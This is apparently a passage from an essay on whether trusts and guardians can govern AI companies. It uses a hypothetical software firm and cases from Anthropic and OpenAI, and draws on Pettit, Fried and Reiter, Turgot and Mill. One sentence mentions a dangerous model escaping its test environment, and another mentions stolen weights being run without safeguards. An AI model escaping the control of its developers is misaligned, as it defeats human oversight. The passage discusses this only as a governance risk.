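Fenwater's towns will probably need much the same software in ten years, but an AI company can become unimportant much sooner, even if its trustees keep all their original votes.

The directors might sell or license the AI that the trust was meant to control. Shareholders must approve a sale of the whole business, but a board can usually license a single valuable model without their approval. Okell's trustees could dismiss directors who did this, though perhaps too late to stop the deal. Anthropic's trust has no vote even on a sale of the whole business, so it would have to rely on the directors it had chosen.

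Someone might also steal a copy of the model's weights. The trust would still control the company, and the company would still have its model, but whoever held the copy could run it without the safeguards. If a company publishes its weights, nobody can recall the copies. Publishing gives up control more permanently than anything in trust law, and it gives control to everyone, including people who would misuse it.

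A trust can hold a company's shares forever, but the company's researchers can still leave. Anthropic exists because seven people left OpenAI in 2020. OpenAI's nonprofit kept all its legal powers over OpenAI, but those powers did not extend to Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main rivals. Fried and Reiter add that Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's leading figures, left after the events of 2023 to found competing ventures.

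Rivals pose the broadest problem. Fried and Reiter argue that if one company gives up a profitable project for the sake of its mission, companies without such guardians will rush to take it up. They point to a change in Anthropic's policy in February 2026. Anthropic had been willing to pause work on a model it classed as dangerous, but said it would no longer do so if a competitor released a comparable or better one. Mowshowitz similarly reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down at the frontier unless the rest of the industry does too.

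This argument is convincing where a rival can build the same thing within months. It is weaker for accidents and theft, because a model that a company never builds cannot escape from its test environment or be stolen, even if other companies run the same risk. A leading company that stops and explains why may also persuade governments to act. So a trust over one company can still do some good, but the third claim fails as a general statement because nobody can guarantee that the company the trust controls will remain important.

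### Kind masters

Suppose the company does stay important and its trustees really control it. The philosopher Philip Pettit would ask whether anyone else is freer as a result. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues against the common view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. He describes a slave whose kind master never gives an unwelcome order. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the master allows it, so he has every reason to keep the master in a good mood.

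Pettit calls this relationship domination. One person dominates another by being able to interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to consider the other's interests and opinions. How likely the interference is doesn't matter. The theory explains why Okell's good character was never enough for the forty towns.

However, Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* (2012) that a government can tax and restrict people without dominating them if they share equally in controlling it. He suggests two rough tests of this: people should be able to look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and when a public decision goes against them, they should be able to attribute it to bad luck rather than somebody's ill will.

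Okell's eleven clauses free the towns from Okell's control, but the new trustees could still decide that Fenwater should stop serving the five smallest towns, which cost more to serve than they pay. The decision would arguably keep the software affordable for the other 35, so an enforcer would struggle to prove a breach. The five towns could only ask the trustees to reconsider, much as they would once have asked Okell.

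The trustees' position is still weaker than hers was. They cannot keep the profits, they must persuade a majority of their colleagues, and an enforcer can take them to court if they break a firm rule. Whether these limits are enough depends partly on what makes a power arbitrary. Frank Lovett, another theorist of domination, thinks a power is arbitrary only to the extent that effective and commonly known rules fail to constrain it. On his account, the rule on fees removes some of the domination even though the towns did not write it. Pettit would welcome the rule too, but would object that the towns have no say in it.

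The two accounts lead to much the same answer for the AI companies, because the companies' trustees and directors work under very broad purposes. They can defend almost any decision about a model as serving "the long-term benefit of humanity". Fried and Reiter describe such guardians as "agents without principals", answerable only to themselves. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for this role is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Pettit objects that other people's freedom should not depend on that gamble, even if it turns out well.

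Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reject this standard because they think freedom depends on how probable interference is. They point out that a large enough group of neighbours could always gang up on anyone, so if the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody would ever be free. On their view, five careful trustees with no money at stake could make people much freer than one ambitious founder would. That is a fair point about the first five trustees, but a permanent trust will have dozens more whom nobody has met yet, and it is hard to say how likely they are to abuse their power.

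The trustees' power also depends on how much people rely on the company. Customers who can switch to another AI company have little to fear from Anthropic's trustees, so competition reduces the trustees' power as well as the trust's usefulness. But switching doesn't protect people whose hospital or bank is harmed by a model they never used.

Pettit accepts unelected officials, such as central bankers, if they work to a public brief and people can challenge their decisions. But a legislature can rewrite a central bank's brief, whereas Okell's lawyer has tried to ensure that nobody can rewrite the trustees' brief. That is largely why her instrument passes the first claim, and it is also why it does badly on the fourth.

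### A switch for investors

Fried and Reiter argue against this kind of permanence from the investors' perspective. A company can reward managers for making profits, but it has no way to measure and reward benefits to humanity. Most critics expect the guardians of such a mission to do too little because founders, investors and staff will wear them down, but Fried and Reiter think the guardians may also do too much. In their view, the guardians of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI harmed investors and then got the opposite of what they wanted.

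Their remedy is a "kill switch" modeled on Anthropic's failsafe, which would let a large majority of investors remove the guardians. They do not expect investors to use it when humanity is in danger, since investors would be in danger too and would fear public criticism or government intervention. They expect investors to use it mostly against unreasonable guardians, and think the threat alone should keep guardians reasonable. OpenAI's investors have a much weaker power. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year, but the Foundation chooses the replacements.

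Fried and Reiter also explain why AI investors can take little reassurance from the long record of foundation-owned companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Hershey trust need their companies to make money to pay for research and a school, respectively. Their guardians and the other shareholders therefore want much the same thing. At OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, the mission may require the company to give up a great deal of profit.

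The obvious objection is that a kill switch returns power to the people the guardians are supposed to restrain. Investors and guardians will usually disagree about whether humanity is in danger, rather than about what to do if it is. They will have incomplete evidence and a profitable model waiting for release, so investors can sincerely believe that the guardians are being unreasonable. If the guardians know this, the threat of the kill switch will make them give way before anyone votes.

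The evidence for the switch is also thin. Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians of this type. Two of the companies had a crisis, and the guardians lost both times. This could mean that the guardians had too much power, or that they had too little to finish what they had started. Fried and Reiter concede that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they do not claim to know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's guardians were easier to remove.

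One detail of their argument is now out of date. They noted that Anthropic's founders could make the switch harder to use if willing to sacrifice profit, and they expected a stock market listing to dilute the founders' holdings. Instead, the listing gave the founders their special share. If Mowshowitz is right about who can now overrule the trust, the switch mainly protects the founders.

Still, there is good reason to have a switch. Trustees can become foolish or corrupt, or just be wrong, and a trust that nobody can correct will keep them in place. But people other than investors could hold the switch.

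### Endowments that outlive their use

Turgot, a French economist who later became the king's finance minister, attacked permanent gifts in a 1757 article for the *Encyclopédie*. He thought that founders could not pass on their zeal, so the people who ran an endowment would sooner or later neglect its purpose or serve themselves. He also thought that even a faithfully run endowment would outlast the need for it. He observed that Europe was still covered with leper houses, although leprosy had almost disappeared long before.

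Turgot concluded that a government was entitled to redirect or abolish old endowments. He wrote that if every person who ever lived had kept a grave, the living would have had to dig up the tombs to find farmland. For most purposes he preferred associations funded by their members' subscriptions, because these would close when people stopped finding them useful.

John Stuart Mill agreed with much of this in an 1833 essay on church and corporation property. He thought it absurd that a person's wishes should bind people centuries later. He argued that founders should be able to direct their gifts only for as long as they could reasonably foresee what would be useful, and that the state should decide after that. But in an 1869 essay he also argued that endowments have value, because independently funded schools keep the government or majority opinion from controlling all of a society's education.

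Both objections are unusually strong when applied to AI. Nobody drafting a trust today can know what an AI company will be doing in ten years, whereas a founder in 1757 could at least be sure that there would be poor and sick people in fifty. A rule about how to test a model may be obsolete within a year, while a broad purpose would leave the trustees freer to do as they like.

Mill's time limit is a sensible compromise. Okell could keep the strict clauses for twenty years and then let somebody review them. But Turgot and Mill both gave the review to the state, and a founder who has watched the American government blacklist an AI company for restricting its own models may hesitate to do the same, for much the reason Mill gave in 1869.

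### Irrevocable, unchangeable and answerable

People who call a transfer of control permanent may mean that the giver cannot take it back, or that nobody can ever change its terms. In either case, the new holders may not be accountable to the people they affect. Okell's eleven clauses make her trust irrevocable and nearly unchangeable, but they leave the trustees accountable mostly to one another.

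Okell could instead let any thirty of the forty towns dismiss a trustee, or change any clause except those that keep the shares and the trust's offices away from her and her allies. She still couldn't undo her gift, but the terms would be much easier to change than before, and the towns that depend on Fenwater would decide when to change them. If the trustees tried to cut off the five smallest towns, those five would need 25 others on their side. They might not get that support, but they could campaign for it instead of pleading with the trustees.

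Under this version, a buyer might offer every town a payment to lift the ban on a sale, or Okell might persuade thirty mayors to help her. The instrument could slow and expose such a campaign by requiring two votes a year apart, with all offers made public. The towns might also hold fees so low that the software decays, but they would bear the consequences of that decision and could reverse it.

So a founder who wants to free the people who depend on a company should aim for a gift that the founder cannot revoke but those people can change. This looks easy for Fenwater, which has forty known customers with elected councils. An AI company may affect almost everyone, and no electorate matches that group. A vote of customers would leave out people who never use the models but may still be harmed by them. Employees and investors are easy to identify but have their own stakes in the company. State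 attorneys general answer to voters, but only those in their own states. California, for example, bargained to keep OpenAI's headquarters.

A national government answers to more people than any of these. It also has armies and intelligence agencies that want to use the models. Trustees who owed their seats to the American government would have found it hard to support Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon.
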